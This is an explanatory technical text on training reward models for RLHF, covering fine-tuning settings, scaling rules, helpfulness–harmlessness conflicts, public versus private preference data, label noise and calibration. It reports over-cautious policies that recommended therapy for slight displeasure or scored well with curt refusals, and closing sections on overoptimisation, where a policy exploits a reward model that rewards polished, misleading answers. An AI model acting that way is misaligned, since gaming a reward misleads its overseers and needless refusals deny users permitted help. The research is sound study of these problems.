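Bai and colleagues had workers rate each other's conversations and found that agreement between workers was a poor guide to quality. Workers who discussed difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores, because choosing between two responses on those subjects was harder. Dropping workers who often disagreed with others would have removed some of the most useful conversations.

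### Settings for fine-tuning

Bai and colleagues fine-tuned models of the same seven sizes that Askell and colleagues used, at one hundredth of the learning rate used in language-model pretraining. They kept the end token and the 1,024-token limit from preference-model pretraining, but raised the limit to 2,048 tokens for the models trained on the online data. The reward model took the whole conversation as input but scored only the last response.

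Fine-tuning made one pass through the data to limit overfitting. On a second pass, a model can reduce its loss by memorising individual pairs. If about a quarter of the labels are wrong, it will learn the wrong order for many of the pairs it memorises. A single pass also means that every pair is new when the model reaches it, so the training curve shows how accuracy grows with the amount of data.

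Later projects used very different batch sizes:

| Training run | Pairs | Pairs per batch | Updates per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldPM fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 128 | 55 |
| WorldPM fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 512 | 195 |
| WorldPM fine-tuned on RLHFlow data | 800,000 | 512 | 1,560 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 26 million | 10,240 | 2,540 |

Wang and colleagues used batches of about 10,000 pairs to pretrain WorldPM on forum votes, but much smaller ones to fine-tune it. A batch of 10,000 would have been larger than the whole HelpSteer2 dataset. Liu and colleagues adopted the large batches for Skywork-Reward-V2 because they saved computation. Very large batches therefore make sense with millions of pairs, but on a typical human-ranked dataset the model would be updated only a few times.

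Fine-tuning can also take more than one pass. Wang and colleagues made at least two and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out pairs from the same dataset. Two passes over HelpSteer2 make only about 110 updates, so a single pass might stop before the model has learned much. Checking held-out loss lets the developer train for longer without guessing when overfitting begins.

Cai and colleagues trained InternLM2's reward model for one pass over 2.4 million pairs, also to prevent overfitting. They filled each batch to a fixed total of 16,384 tokens instead of using a fixed number of pairs, which reduces padding. They also changed the pairwise loss to give less weight to easy pairs:

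loss = −[1 − 2 × max(0, p − 0.5)]² × log p

Here p is the probability that the model gives the labeller's choice. When the model orders a pair correctly with a score gap of 1, p is 0.73 and the loss falls from the usual 0.31 to 0.09. At a gap of 3, the loss is almost zero. If the model orders the pair incorrectly, the factor in brackets is 1 and the loss is unchanged.

Pairs that the model already handles well count for less in training. This could make wrong labels more harmful, because mislabelled pairs tend to keep their full weight while correctly labelled ones lose theirs.

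A second term keeps each score r between −5 and 5:

penalty = −0.02 × [log(r + 5) + log(5 − r)]

The penalty rises without limit as a score approaches either end of the range. Cai and colleagues added it so they could reuse the same reinforcement learning settings with each new reward model. The penalty is lowest at a score of 0, so it also fixes the zero point of the scores, which the pairwise loss leaves arbitrary.

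### More comparisons or a larger model?

A developer with a limited budget can collect more comparisons or train a larger reward model. Bai and colleagues fitted a rule to their results on helpfulness data:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(D / (8 × 10⁴))

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm here, but elsewhere it gives log(64) as about 4.2, which is the natural logarithm. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.303, so the effects of tenfold increases are:

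- ten times the parameters: 0.007 × 2.303 = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points
- ten times the comparisons: 0.015 × 2.303 = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

With base-10 logarithms, the gains would be only 0.7 and 1.5 points. These are some predictions of the rule with natural logarithms:

| Parameters | Comparisons | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 billion | 80,000 | 69.9% |
| 52 billion | 8,000 | 68.1% |
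| 52 billion | 80,000 | 71.5% |
| 52 billion | 800,000 | 75.0% |

By this rule, a model would have to be about 140 times as large to gain the same 3.5 points from size alone. Adding comparisons also has diminishing returns. Going from 8,000 to 80,000 takes 72,000 new comparisons, and the next 3.5 points take another 720,000, more than four times as many as Anthropic collected in the whole project. However, a developer pays for comparisons once and can reuse them, while a larger reward model takes more computation for every response it scores.

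The last row of the table extrapolates well beyond the data, since the first two batches contained only 96,000 helpfulness comparisons. The rule also sets no upper limit on accuracy. It predicts that the 52-billion-parameter model would reach 80% with about 22 million comparisons, which would be impossible if label noise limits accuracy to about 75%.

The same rule may not hold for other data. Bai and colleagues found less regular results when they included red-teaming comparisons. On Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation data, they saw performance change abruptly somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters, and speculated that this was because a 6-billion-parameter model had generated the data. The rule is more useful as evidence that more data and larger models both help, with diminishing returns, than as a formula for planning another project.

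### When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

A reward model trained only on Anthropic's helpfulness data does far worse than chance on Anthropic's harmlessness data, and vice versa. A model scores below chance only if it has learned a preference that the other dataset contradicts. Suppose a user asks how to rob a bank, and one response gives a plan while the other refuses. A model trained only on helpfulness will probably prefer the plan, but the refusal is labelled as better in the harmlessness data.

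UltraRM shows the same reversal in another team's results. It did well on the helpfulness comparisons, but Cai and colleagues report an accuracy of 37.0% on the harmlessness ones. Always picking the response it scored lower would have been right 63.0% of the time.

Bai and colleagues tested how much mixing helps by varying the share of each kind of data in steps of 10%, keeping the total at 42,000 comparisons. For large models, average accuracy on the two tests rose steeply once the mixture contained some of both kinds, then changed little across a wide range of mixtures. Small models were more sensitive to the proportions, and their accuracy peaked more clearly near an even split.

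They also kept all the data and changed the weight of the harmlessness loss:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Average accuracy was higher with λ at 2 or 3 than at 1. The first two batches have about 2.2 helpfulness comparisons for each red-teaming one, so giving the red-teaming comparisons a weight of 2 roughly balances the influence of the two types. Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the smallest model but by only 1.5% in the largest.

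Bai and colleagues suggest that the models first recognise the kind of request and then apply the matching standard, and that large models do this better. Another of their experiments makes this plausible. They measured how far the hidden states for a prompt were from those of typical helpfulness prompts. In the middle layers of the 52-billion-parameter model, this distance was larger for a random red-teaming prompt than for a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time, even though the method used no red-teaming examples. With ten examples, a simple classifier reached 94% on the same measure. The kind of request is therefore easy to identify from a large language model's hidden states, although the experiment doesn't show that the reward model uses this information.

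Mixing different kinds of data doesn't always cause such a conflict. A good summary, for example, doesn't require the opposite of what makes a chat response helpful. When the researchers combined the helpfulness and harmlessness data with Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation comparisons, large models did as well on each test as models trained only on that kind of data.

Mixing the data slightly affected how well the scores predicted people's choices. Models trained only on helpfulness data gave accurate probabilities, while models trained on both kinds were slightly underconfident, meaning that people chose the higher-scoring response somewhat more often than the score gap implied.

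### Why good refusals were missing

Reward models trained on the mixed data could tell harmful responses from harmless ones, but the data contained little evidence about what makes one refusal better than another. Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's policies gave the same exaggerated response to any sensitive message. They recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure.

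Bai and colleagues trace part of this problem to asking workers to pick the more harmful response. For a single pair, this gives the same ranking as asking for the less harmful one. But the conversation then continued from the harmful response, so workers went on to compare ways of continuing a conversation that had already gone wrong. They rarely saw what would have happened after a good refusal.

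When a user asks for help hurting someone, a short refusal is safe, but a better response might explain why the plan is wrong, ask what happened and try to change the user's mind. The researchers call an assistant that does this a "hostage negotiator". If the worker always continues from the more harmful response, the dataset has almost no examples of the assistant keeping up such a conversation over several turns. The reward model then learns what to avoid, and a policy can get a high score with a reply like "I can't answer that".

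The choice of models probably made the gap worse. About 95% of the red-teaming comparisons came from the base batch, and none came from the online batch. Better policies added new examples of helpful responses but could add almost no examples of better refusals.

Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. This changed how often the policy practised each kind of request, but the reward model still had no examples of a skilled refusal. For future work, they recommended having workers continue from the best response even while red-teaming. Early versions of the task had asked for the less harmful response, but some workers were confused by having to provoke bad behaviour and then choose against it, and they made labelling errors. The new instructions would need to explain the task more clearly.

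### Separate models or conditional prompts

Meta dealt with the conflict by training two reward models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes one for helpfulness and one for safety, both started from chat models. Neither trained on just one kind of data:

| Reward model | Main data | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons | an equal amount, drawn from Meta's safety comparisons and public datasets |
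| Safety | Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, 90% in total | helpfulness comparisons from Meta and public datasets, 10% |

Meta chose these proportions after extensive experiments. Including some helpfulness data in the safety model's training data makes sense because two responses can both be safe while one is much more useful. With two reward models, a developer can change the balance between helpfulness and safety without retraining them. But the second reward model increases the number of networks PPO needs from four to five, and the developer has to decide how to combine the two scores, including when safety should override helpfulness.

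To avoid using several reward models, Cai and colleagues trained a single one for InternLM2. Each training example included a system prompt, a short instruction placed before the conversation, to indicate which kind of preference applied. The reward model could use these prompts from the start because it was built on a chat model that had already learned to follow such instructions. During reinforcement learning, the software adds the appropriate prompt before scoring a response, and the policy never sees that prompt.

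They compared this model with one trained on the same mixture without the prompts:

| Test | Without prompts | With prompts | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness, base | 73.3% | 75.1% | 1.8 |
| Anthropic helpfulness, online | 64.5% | 67.0% | 2.5 |
| Anthropic harmlessness, base | 72.5% | 73.2% | 0.7 |
| OpenAI summaries | 68.3% | 75.4% | 7.1 |
| Reddit replies | 69.2% | 75.8% | 6.5 |
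| Mathematics | 72.1% | 77.2% | 5.1 |

The prompts, which identify the group whose preferences the model should predict, helped on every test, but least on harmlessness. Even without them, the 7-billion-parameter model was well above chance on both helpfulness and harmlessness, as Bai and colleagues' results with mixed data would suggest. A harmful request is usually recognisable from its text, so the prompt adds little. It adds more for summaries and Reddit replies, where labellers or voters may have had standards that a reader couldn't infer from the text.

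That advantage depends on choosing the right prompt. Researchers know which dataset each benchmark pair comes from, but in reinforcement learning the software has to assign every request to a category, and some requests fit more than one. A question about medication doses might need both a helpful answer and some caution, and a prompt that mentions only one could lead the model to reward the wrong response.

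Using a separate safety model or a system prompt doesn't make up for missing examples. If the safety data contain only curt refusals and harmful answers, neither method adds evidence about skilled refusals.

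## Do models trained on public and private preference data generalise differently?

Reward models usually do best on comparisons like the ones they trained on, whether public or private. Nobody has shown that ownership itself makes a difference. Private comparisons tend to differ from public ones in who wrote the responses, who judged them and what instructions the judges followed, and any of these could explain the results published so far.

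Preference data comes from three main kinds of source:

| Source | Who judges | Who writes the responses | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum votes | users of a website | other users | StackExchange, SHP |
| Released annotation sets | hired labellers, crowdworkers or language models | mostly language models | Anthropic's comparisons, OpenAI's summaries, HelpSteer2 |
| Unreleased comparisons | labellers following the developer's guidelines | mostly the developer's own models | sets owned by Alibaba and Meta |

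SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) contains pairs of replies from Reddit forums such as AskEngineers and AskCulinary. HelpSteer2 comes from the chip company Nvidia.

Publishing a dataset doesn't change its contents. A model trained on Anthropic's comparisons the day before the company released them would have been no different from one trained the day after. If models trained on public and private data generalise differently, the cause is probably something correlated with ownership.

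### The Qwen experiment

The most direct evidence is a small table in Bai and colleagues' Qwen report. It gives the accuracy of Alibaba's reward model after preference-model pretraining (PMP) and again after fine-tuning on the company's own comparisons.

To build the fine-tuning data, the researchers sorted prompts with about 6,600 tags and chose a varied set. Qwen models of several sizes wrote the responses, annotators scored them under a standard guideline, and the researchers used the scores to form preference pairs. Fine-tuning made one pass through the data in batches of 64 pairs.

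Two of the seven test sets are private. Helpful-base contains responses from Qwen models without RLHF, and Helpful-online includes responses from models with it.

| Test set | Status | After PMP | After fine-tuning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Helpful-base | private | 62.68% | 74.78% | +12.10 |
| Qwen Helpful-online | private | 61.62% | 69.71% | +8.09 |
| Anthropic Helpful-base | public | 76.52% | 73.98% | −2.54 |
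| Anthropic Helpful-online | public | 65.43% | 64.57% | −0.86 |
| OpenAI summaries | public | 69.60% | 69.99% | +0.39 |
| Stanford SHP | public | 60.05% | 60.10% | +0.05 |
| OpenAI PRM800K | public | 70.59% | 70.52% | −0.07 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by an average of 10.1 points on the private sets and lowered it by an average of 0.6 points on the public ones. Most of the gain was therefore specific to Alibaba's comparisons, or at least did not carry over to the five public sets.

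After fine-tuning, the model still works on data from outside Alibaba, with 74.0% accuracy on Anthropic's base comparisons and 74.8% on Alibaba's. Its large gain on Alibaba's sets comes partly from its poor accuracy on them before fine-tuning.

The table also doesn't show how a model fine-tuned on Anthropic's comparisons performs on Alibaba's test sets. Such a model might have gained 10 points on Anthropic's test sets and nothing on Alibaba's, so we can't conclude from the table that private data transfers worse than public data.

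Chance could explain at least one of the falls in accuracy on Anthropic's sets. The table doesn't give test-set sizes, but if a set has 2,000 pairs and fine-tuning changes the model's choice on 15% of them, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about 0.9 points. Chance could easily produce a fall of 0.86 points in that case, though a fall of 2.54 would probably be real.

Label noise makes the changes harder to compare. With the 24.5% error rate estimated earlier for Anthropic's data, a measured loss of 2.5 points would be a real loss of about 5. If only 10% of Alibaba's labels were wrong, the 12.1-point gain would be a real gain of about 15.

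A lower score on Anthropic's labels doesn't necessarily mean a worse reward model. For example, a model that unlearned the workers' preference for web addresses would predict their labels less accurately.

### What else differed between the sets

Ownership is only one of several differences between Alibaba's comparisons and the public ones:

- **Responses.** Qwen models wrote the responses in both the fine-tuning data and the private test sets. Anthropic's models wrote the responses in Anthropic's sets.
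- **Instructions.** Alibaba's annotators followed a standard guideline, whereas Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant.
- **Form of the label.** Alibaba's annotators scored responses, and Anthropic's workers chose between two.
- **Language.** The public sets are in English. Alibaba tested its chat models on 300 Chinese instructions, so its preference data may also be partly Chinese.
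- **Date.** Anthropic's responses came from models of 2022 or earlier, and Alibaba's came from newer ones.

The form of the label can affect what a reward model learns. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated each of two responses on a five-point scale and also chose between them. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Turning ratings into pairs discards those preferences, and the researchers found in early experiments that Bradley–Terry models trained on such pairs were comparatively poor. A reward model trained on pairs made from ratings may therefore learn less about close decisions, which are common in datasets of direct choices.

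Each of these differences favours the private test sets, because Alibaba's training data matches them and not the public ones. The result would probably be the same if Alibaba had published all of its data.

### Were the public sets out-of-distribution?

Bai and colleagues conclude that the PMP model has "high generalization capabilities on out-of-distribution data". That conclusion depends on the data used in PMP. They describe a vast set of queries, each with two responses and a preference, but don't name the sources.

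*When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, a 2026 paper on transfer between kinds of preference data, counts a test as zero-shot transfer only if the researchers use no examples from the target domain to train the labelling model, produce the labels or tune the reward model's head. It defines a domain as a source with its own prompts, response styles, annotation protocol and quirks. By this strict standard, whether a test counts as zero-shot transfer must be judged separately for each public set in the Qwen table.

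Anthropic's sets are the most doubtful evidence of generalisation. The PMP model scored 76.5% on the base comparisons, while reward models fine-tuned on human rankings, including Anthropic's own, scored 74% to 75%. Label noise probably limits accuracy to not much more than that, and a model that had never seen this kind of data would be unlikely to beat all of them. PMP plausibly included Anthropic's published training pairs, which anyone could download by 2023. If so, the test was close to in-distribution for the PMP model, and the later fall of 2.5 points would be partial forgetting.

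Alibaba's pretraining data probably contained few Reddit votes, although the original PMP recipe includes them. Its model scored 60% on SHP, which is low for a model pretrained on such votes. InternLM2's reward model reached 69.2% on Reddit replies even without its special prompts. SHP is therefore more likely to be out-of-distribution for Alibaba's model than Anthropic's sets are.

OpenAI's summary data covers a different task from chat, and its labellers had their own instructions, although the posts being summarised come from Reddit. PRM800K is even further from chat preferences because it consists of people's judgements of individual steps in solutions to maths problems, where a better answer is a more correct one. Both datasets clearly differ from Alibaba's fine-tuning data, but either could have been in the PMP mixture.

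Distribution shifts also vary in size. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) uses a move from AskEngineers to AskCulinary as an example of a near shift, since the platform and format stay the same while the subject and style of argument change. Moving from Alibaba's chat comparisons to Anthropic's is a larger shift, and moving to PRM800K is probably larger still.

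### Public datasets have a home advantage too

Models trained on public datasets also show the pattern in the Qwen table, which they shouldn't if privacy caused it. While developing Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public datasets and tested each model on the same seven benchmarks. One benchmark consists of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

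| Training data | Accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes (100,000-pair set) | 69.4% | 61.7% |
| Chatbot Arena votes (55,000-pair set) | 67.1% | 62.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.4% | 68.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 61.5% | 63.6% |
| Best single collection, a mixture made for the OLMo 2 model | 63.1% | 69.4% |
| Anthropic's harmlessness and red-teaming data | 41.9% | 44.8% |

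The model trained on the larger Arena set predicted Arena votes better than any of the other 38 models, but its overall average was 7.7 points below the best. Like Alibaba's model, it had an advantage on preferences from the same source as its training data, even though that data is public.

The averages also range from 44.8% to 69.4% within public data, so knowing that a dataset is public doesn't predict how well it will generalise. This range isn't purely a measure of data quality, because the collections differ greatly in size. With a batch size of 256, one pass over HelpSteer2 takes fewer than 30 updates.

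A small experiment on humour tests the same thing in both directions. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) reports accuracy for models trained on each of three sources and tested on all of them. The models judged two texts together:

| Trained on | Reddit test | ScaleAI test | Humor Arena test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| ScaleAI | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

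The Reddit model was very accurate on Reddit but close to chance elsewhere. The ScaleAI model, however, was more accurate on Reddit than on its own test set, which suggests that many of the Reddit pairs are easy. The Reddit model had apparently also learned features that worked only on Reddit. The researchers attribute the asymmetry to a mixture of general qualities, such as a clear punchline, and the tastes of particular communities.

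Models that scored each text separately generally transferred worse. The one trained on ScaleAI reached only 46% on Reddit. This is a concern for standard reward models, which also score one response at a time. However, these particular models were weak even on their own test sets, at 45% to 63%. Humour is an unusually subjective task, so the gaps may also be larger than for ordinary chat.

### What Meta gained from its own comparisons

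Meta collected more than 1 million comparisons for its Llama 2 models. *Llama 2* compares this dataset with public ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, StackExchange and others. Meta's conversations had more turns and were longer on average. This difference could matter for a chat assistant regardless of who owns the data, because a reward model trained on short exchanges has few examples of how to judge the tenth reply in a long conversation.

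However, Meta trained its reward models partly on public data, including Anthropic's, so their accuracy on that data can't measure how well they generalise to an unfamiliar source.

The clearest advantage of private collection is that a developer can keep collecting comparisons as its own chat models change, as Meta did. A public dataset only contains responses from models that existed when it was made. In the Qwen table, the 8.1-point gain on Helpful-online may be the most useful to Alibaba, because that set includes responses from RLHF-trained Qwen models, which are the responses its reward model has to score.

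That kind of advantage doesn't have to carry over to general tests. Liu and colleagues report that InternLM2's reward models were trained on 2.4 million private pairs and that the 20-billion-parameter version averaged 67.1% across seven benchmarks. ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 700,000 pairs from eight public sources, averaged 67.4%. The private dataset was more than three times as large and was used in a larger model, but it gave no visible advantage. The underlying language models differ, so this doesn't show that the two datasets are equally good.

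### Forums compared with each other

The forum comparison in Wang and colleagues' WorldPM work holds more of these factors constant, with the same starting model and 800,000 pairs per forum. All of the pairs are public, people outside any AI company wrote most of the text, and votes supply every label. The full results also cover models trained on single subjects:

| Training data | RewardBench | RMB | Questions with known answers | Chatbot Arena votes | RM-Bench |
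|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange, all subjects | 84.4% | 76.7% | 62.1% | 62.8% | 72.5% |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 83.3% | 75.0% | 62.0% | 62.9% | 75.0% |
| StackExchange, programming only | 83.3% | 75.0% | 63.0% | 63.3% | 74.9% |
| StackExchange, other subjects only | 85.7% | 76.2% | 62.0% | 62.7% | 72.3% |
| Reddit | 77.0% | 59.5% | 59.4% | 55.1% | 60.7% |
| Quora | 69.0% | 66.1% | 57.7% | 60.2% | 60.9% |
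| ArmoRM, for reference | 89.8% | 72.3% | 64.3% | 60.2% | 75.4% |

A model trained only on votes on maths answers predicted Chatbot Arena votes as well as one trained on all of StackExchange, and it was almost as good on the general benchmarks. Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences are largely independent of subject.

In the same table, changing the subject within StackExchange moved RewardBench accuracy by at most 2.4 points, while changing the forum moved it by up to 15.4. StackExchange users seem to reward similar qualities across subjects, such as a complete and correct explanation. Quora and Reddit users may reward other qualities or vote less consistently. StackExchange also moderates its content more strictly.

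Pretraining probably makes this transfer possible. The language model already has features that distinguish a careful answer from a careless one in many subjects. It mainly learns from the votes which of those features to reward, and it can learn this from maths answers too.

Comparing a reward model trained on StackExchange votes with ArmoRM, which was trained on released annotations, gives a rough comparison of the two kinds of data. The StackExchange model predicted Arena votes better and was more accurate on RMB, but ArmoRM did better on RewardBench, RM-Bench and questions with known answers. Forum votes can therefore compete with released annotations, even though StackExchange users weren't judging chatbots. ArmoRM uses a different language model, so small gaps in the scores say little about the training data.

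Wang and colleagues also trained models on each of the three forums and on HelpSteer2, and tested each model on the other sources. StackExchange generalised best among the forums. HelpSteer2 has less than 1% as many pairs, so differences between it and the forums could come from the amount of data as well as the kind. Accuracies also can't be compared between test sets, because some sets are harder than others.

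### Are votes wrong when a reward model disagrees?

When Wang and colleagues removed the Quora pairs on which an existing reward model disagreed with the votes, the Quora-trained model's RewardBench accuracy rose from 69.0% to 85.4%, slightly above that of the model trained on unfiltered StackExchange data. The remaining pairs were still public, so the difference between public and private data can't explain the improvement.

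The researchers then trained models on the pairs that the filter would have removed. The model trained on the strongest disagreements scored 15.8% on RewardBench, so choosing the response it scored lower would have been right 84.2% of the time. These pairs contain plenty of information, but their labels are backwards by the benchmark's standard.

The votes may have been mistakes, but Wang and colleagues argue that the filter merely makes the data match the reward model's preferences. Their experiment can't settle this, because the filter selected pairs where the votes contradicted a model that does well on RewardBench. Training on those votes was almost certain to produce a model that does badly on it, whether or not the votes were mistakes.

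Liu and colleagues asked people. They sampled pairs that different filters had kept or reversed and checked whether human judges agreed:

| Filter | Agreement with kept labels | Agreement with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary reward models combined | 71% | 60% |
| Reward model from their first stage | 78% | 79% |
| That model plus one trained only on human-verified labels | 86% | 92% |

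People agreed with only 60% of the label reversals made by ordinary reward models, so Wang and colleagues were right to be cautious about using such models to correct votes. With better models, most reversals were corrections. Filtering is therefore more useful with a better model, but building a good filter requires some carefully checked human labels.

### Turning public data into a better dataset

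Skywork-Reward-V2 is the strongest evidence that the texts in public datasets are not the main problem. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million public pairs and eventually kept 26 million. Language models wrote the prompts or responses in more than 99% of the full collection. The curation process has two stages:

1. Start with 80,000 pairs. Language models describe each one, including the type of task, how controversial the choice is and what a good response needs.
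2. Have people check some of the pairs, forming a "gold" set for testing, and have language models label others, forming a "silver" set for training.
3. Train a reward model on the silver set and find the gold pairs it gets wrong or is unsure about.
4. Retrieve similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Language models label them with human-checked examples in the prompt, and people check some more. Repeat this for eight rounds, until about 1 million pairs have accumulated.
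5. Process the remaining tens of millions automatically, using the best reward model so far and a second one trained only on human-verified labels. Keep pairs on which the judges agree with the original label, and send doubtful ones back to language models.

The fourth step focuses on the reward model's weaknesses. For each gold pair the model gets wrong, the software retrieves eight similar pairs. If the model is right with probability p, the software retrieves 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, which is four for p = 0.6 and one for p = 0.9.

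The annotators could use search engines and language models, had to look up factual claims, and had a language model run any code. In a separate test, the benefit of human labels depended on how they were collected. Labels from people who saw only the conversation raised the reward model's average score by 0.4 points. Adding the descriptions raised it by 1.1, and the full procedure by 3.2.

Pooling the public collections without this curation gave an average of 68.9%, below the 69.4% from the best single collection. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on curated data averaged 85.8%. In an experiment on the first stage alone, uncurated data reached 72.2% after eight rounds, and automatic filtering without human guidance reached 74.2%. Human-guided filtering reached 79.0%, or 83.0% when it also reversed labels that looked wrong.

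Fewer than 20 annotators produced about 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months. The total of about 100,000 labels made up 0.4% of the final dataset, and each label cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

The curated dataset is hard to classify as public or private. Its texts were public, but the company supplied new human judgements, and many of the other labels came from commercial models such as Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini. The combined verdicts of the language models used for labelling averaged 86.0% on the same seven benchmarks, close to the reward model's 85.8%, so some of the improvement probably came from a smaller network learning those models' judgement. Human guidance clearly mattered too, since the results were worse without it.

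### How much noise is in the labels?

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia measured the noise in their own annotations more carefully than most. Three to five people judged almost every HelpSteer2 pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The researchers then cleaned the results:

1. Keep the three judgements closest to each other.
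2. Drop the pair if those three still differ by more than 2 points.
3. Average the three and round the result.
4. Drop the pair if the rounded average is zero.

For example, judgements of −3, −1, 2 and 3 are reduced to −1, 2 and 3. These span 4 points, so the pair is removed. The second step removed 10% of the pairs, and the fourth removed the 22% of samples with no clear winner. The final dataset has 7,118 pairs.

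The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They weighted each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of 6 points counts nine times as much as a gap of 2.

| Data | Kappa |
|---|---|
| All judgements | 0.489 |
| Outlying judgements and widely split pairs removed | 0.843 |
| Pairs without a clear winner also removed | 0.878 |

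Part of this rise in agreement is automatic, because only the three closest judgements are kept. The final figure shows that the remaining labels are consistent, but it doesn't show that people agree this much about chat responses. Dropping near-ties also leaves fewer close comparisons for training the reward model.

Clean labels seem to help on difficult comparisons. Wang and colleagues cite earlier results for 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on the hard chat section of RewardBench. Models trained on Anthropic's comparisons, the volunteer-built Open Assistant dataset or the first HelpSteer never exceeded 60%, while one trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. The choice of loss mattered much less than the choice of public dataset. In the newer paper, models trained on the same data with different losses scored between 78.5% and 83.5%.

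However, a high RewardBench score can be misleading. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this project's reward model scored 93.9% on RewardBench but averaged 71.6% across all seven benchmarks. A Skywork model trained on curated data averaged 75.2% with only 1.7 billion parameters.

### An experiment that would separate ownership from everything else

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* compares four public preference datasets while keeping some other factors the same. It trains reward heads on the same frozen Llama model, using 10,000 pairs each from SHP, UltraFeedback, Anthropic's comparisons and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. It evaluates them all on the same test set, relabelled by a Skywork reward model.

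Accuracy depended on how widely the reward model separated responses and on "connectivity", a measure of how well the training comparisons cover those in the test. A dataset can therefore have good labels and still transfer badly because it lacks comparisons between the relevant kinds of response. This design controls for the amount of data and the language model, but all four datasets are public, and the test questions come from one of them.

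A test of ownership would need a developer to share a private dataset with researchers. The next step would be to exchange the labellers, so that the same texts have labels from both groups:

| | Developer's labellers and guidelines | Public dataset's labellers and guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from the developer's models | dataset 1 | dataset 2 |
| Responses from the public dataset | dataset 3 | dataset 4 |

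Both groups should label everything from scratch, at the same time, by choosing between two responses. The four datasets should have the same number of pairs and similar prompts. Researchers would train several reward models on each dataset and test them on held-out pairs from all four, which gives 16 average accuracies. With 10,000 test pairs per dataset, the standard error of each model's accuracy would be at most half a percentage point.

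Any difference in generalisation comes mainly from the text if models do well whenever the training and test responses share a source, and mainly from the labellers and their guidelines if models do well whenever the same group labelled both sets. A third group of people could judge a sample from every test set to check whether one set simply has noisier labels.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) notes that some projects build reward models on base models and others on chat models already trained on human feedback. A chat model brings in preferences from its developer's private data, even if the reward model then trains only on public comparisons. The choice of starting model can also change scores a lot. On the same curated data, the Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 85.8%, compared with 79.3% for the one built on Qwen3-8B. The experiment should therefore start from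 a base model with no preference training.

Exchanging texts and labellers measures only the things that accompany ownership, so it would not isolate the effect of ownership itself. To do that, a developer could split one new dataset at random, publish half and keep the other half private. Reward models trained on the two halves should perform equally well at first. A year later, the developer would repeat the training with a new base model whose pretraining text included the published half. A gap that appeared only then would be an effect of publication.

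## How far can the score be trusted once a policy is optimised against it?

A reward model's score is most reliable for responses like those the model was trained on, and the score becomes less reliable as a policy learns to raise it. The tests described so far mostly use fixed pairs of responses. Reinforcement learning is a harder test because it moves the policy toward whatever scores well, including responses that the reward model overrates. Researchers use the term overoptimisation for further training that raises the score but lowers the real quality of the responses.

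### Are the predicted probabilities right?

A reward model is calibrated if people choose the higher-scoring response as often as the score gap implies, for example 73% of the time for a gap of 1. Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that orders 73% of pairs correctly but scores the two responses in every pair 3 points apart is badly overconfident, because a gap of 3 implies 95% accuracy.

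Bai and colleagues at Anthropic checked calibration on a held-out 35% of the comparisons from their first two batches and found it was good for models trained on helpfulness data. If a policy's reward rises by 1, people should therefore prefer its new responses to its old ones about 73% of the time, as long as the new responses resemble the training data and their scores stay within the tested range.

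Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers raised the minimum score that both responses had to reach. It also fell from 74% on the base batch to 70% on the rejection-sampling batch and 67% on the online batch, which fits the same pattern. This doesn't prove that the model was poorly calibrated, because better responses have closer scores, and even a perfectly calibrated model is right only 62% of the time when the gap is 0.5. Bai and colleagues still concluded that calibration gets worse at high scores, where they had little training data, and their later experiments support this conclusion.

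A few of the reward model's confident mistakes suggest what a policy could exploit. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the model was right 86% of the time but badly wrong on three pairs, each time preferring a polished, misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. One of these answers, about US presidential elections, gives the total number of electors as 270, when it is 538. Anthropic's researchers wrote that answer, so it probably differs from the model-written training data, but a policy could learn to write similar ones if they score well.

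*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) compares newer reward models on RewardBench 2 by converting their scores for four responses into probabilities. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate too, but the correlation was imperfect, so a developer who needs reliable probabilities has to check calibration as well as accuracy.

### Checking one reward model with another

The most reliable way to detect overoptimisation is to have people compare policies from different points in training, but this requires new human labels. Bai and colleagues also used a test that needed no new labels. They split their first two batches into halves of about 70,000 comparisons and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one model and used the other only to score the results. Because the zero point of each model's scores is arbitrary, they subtracted each model's average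 score on a held-out dataset before comparing the two.

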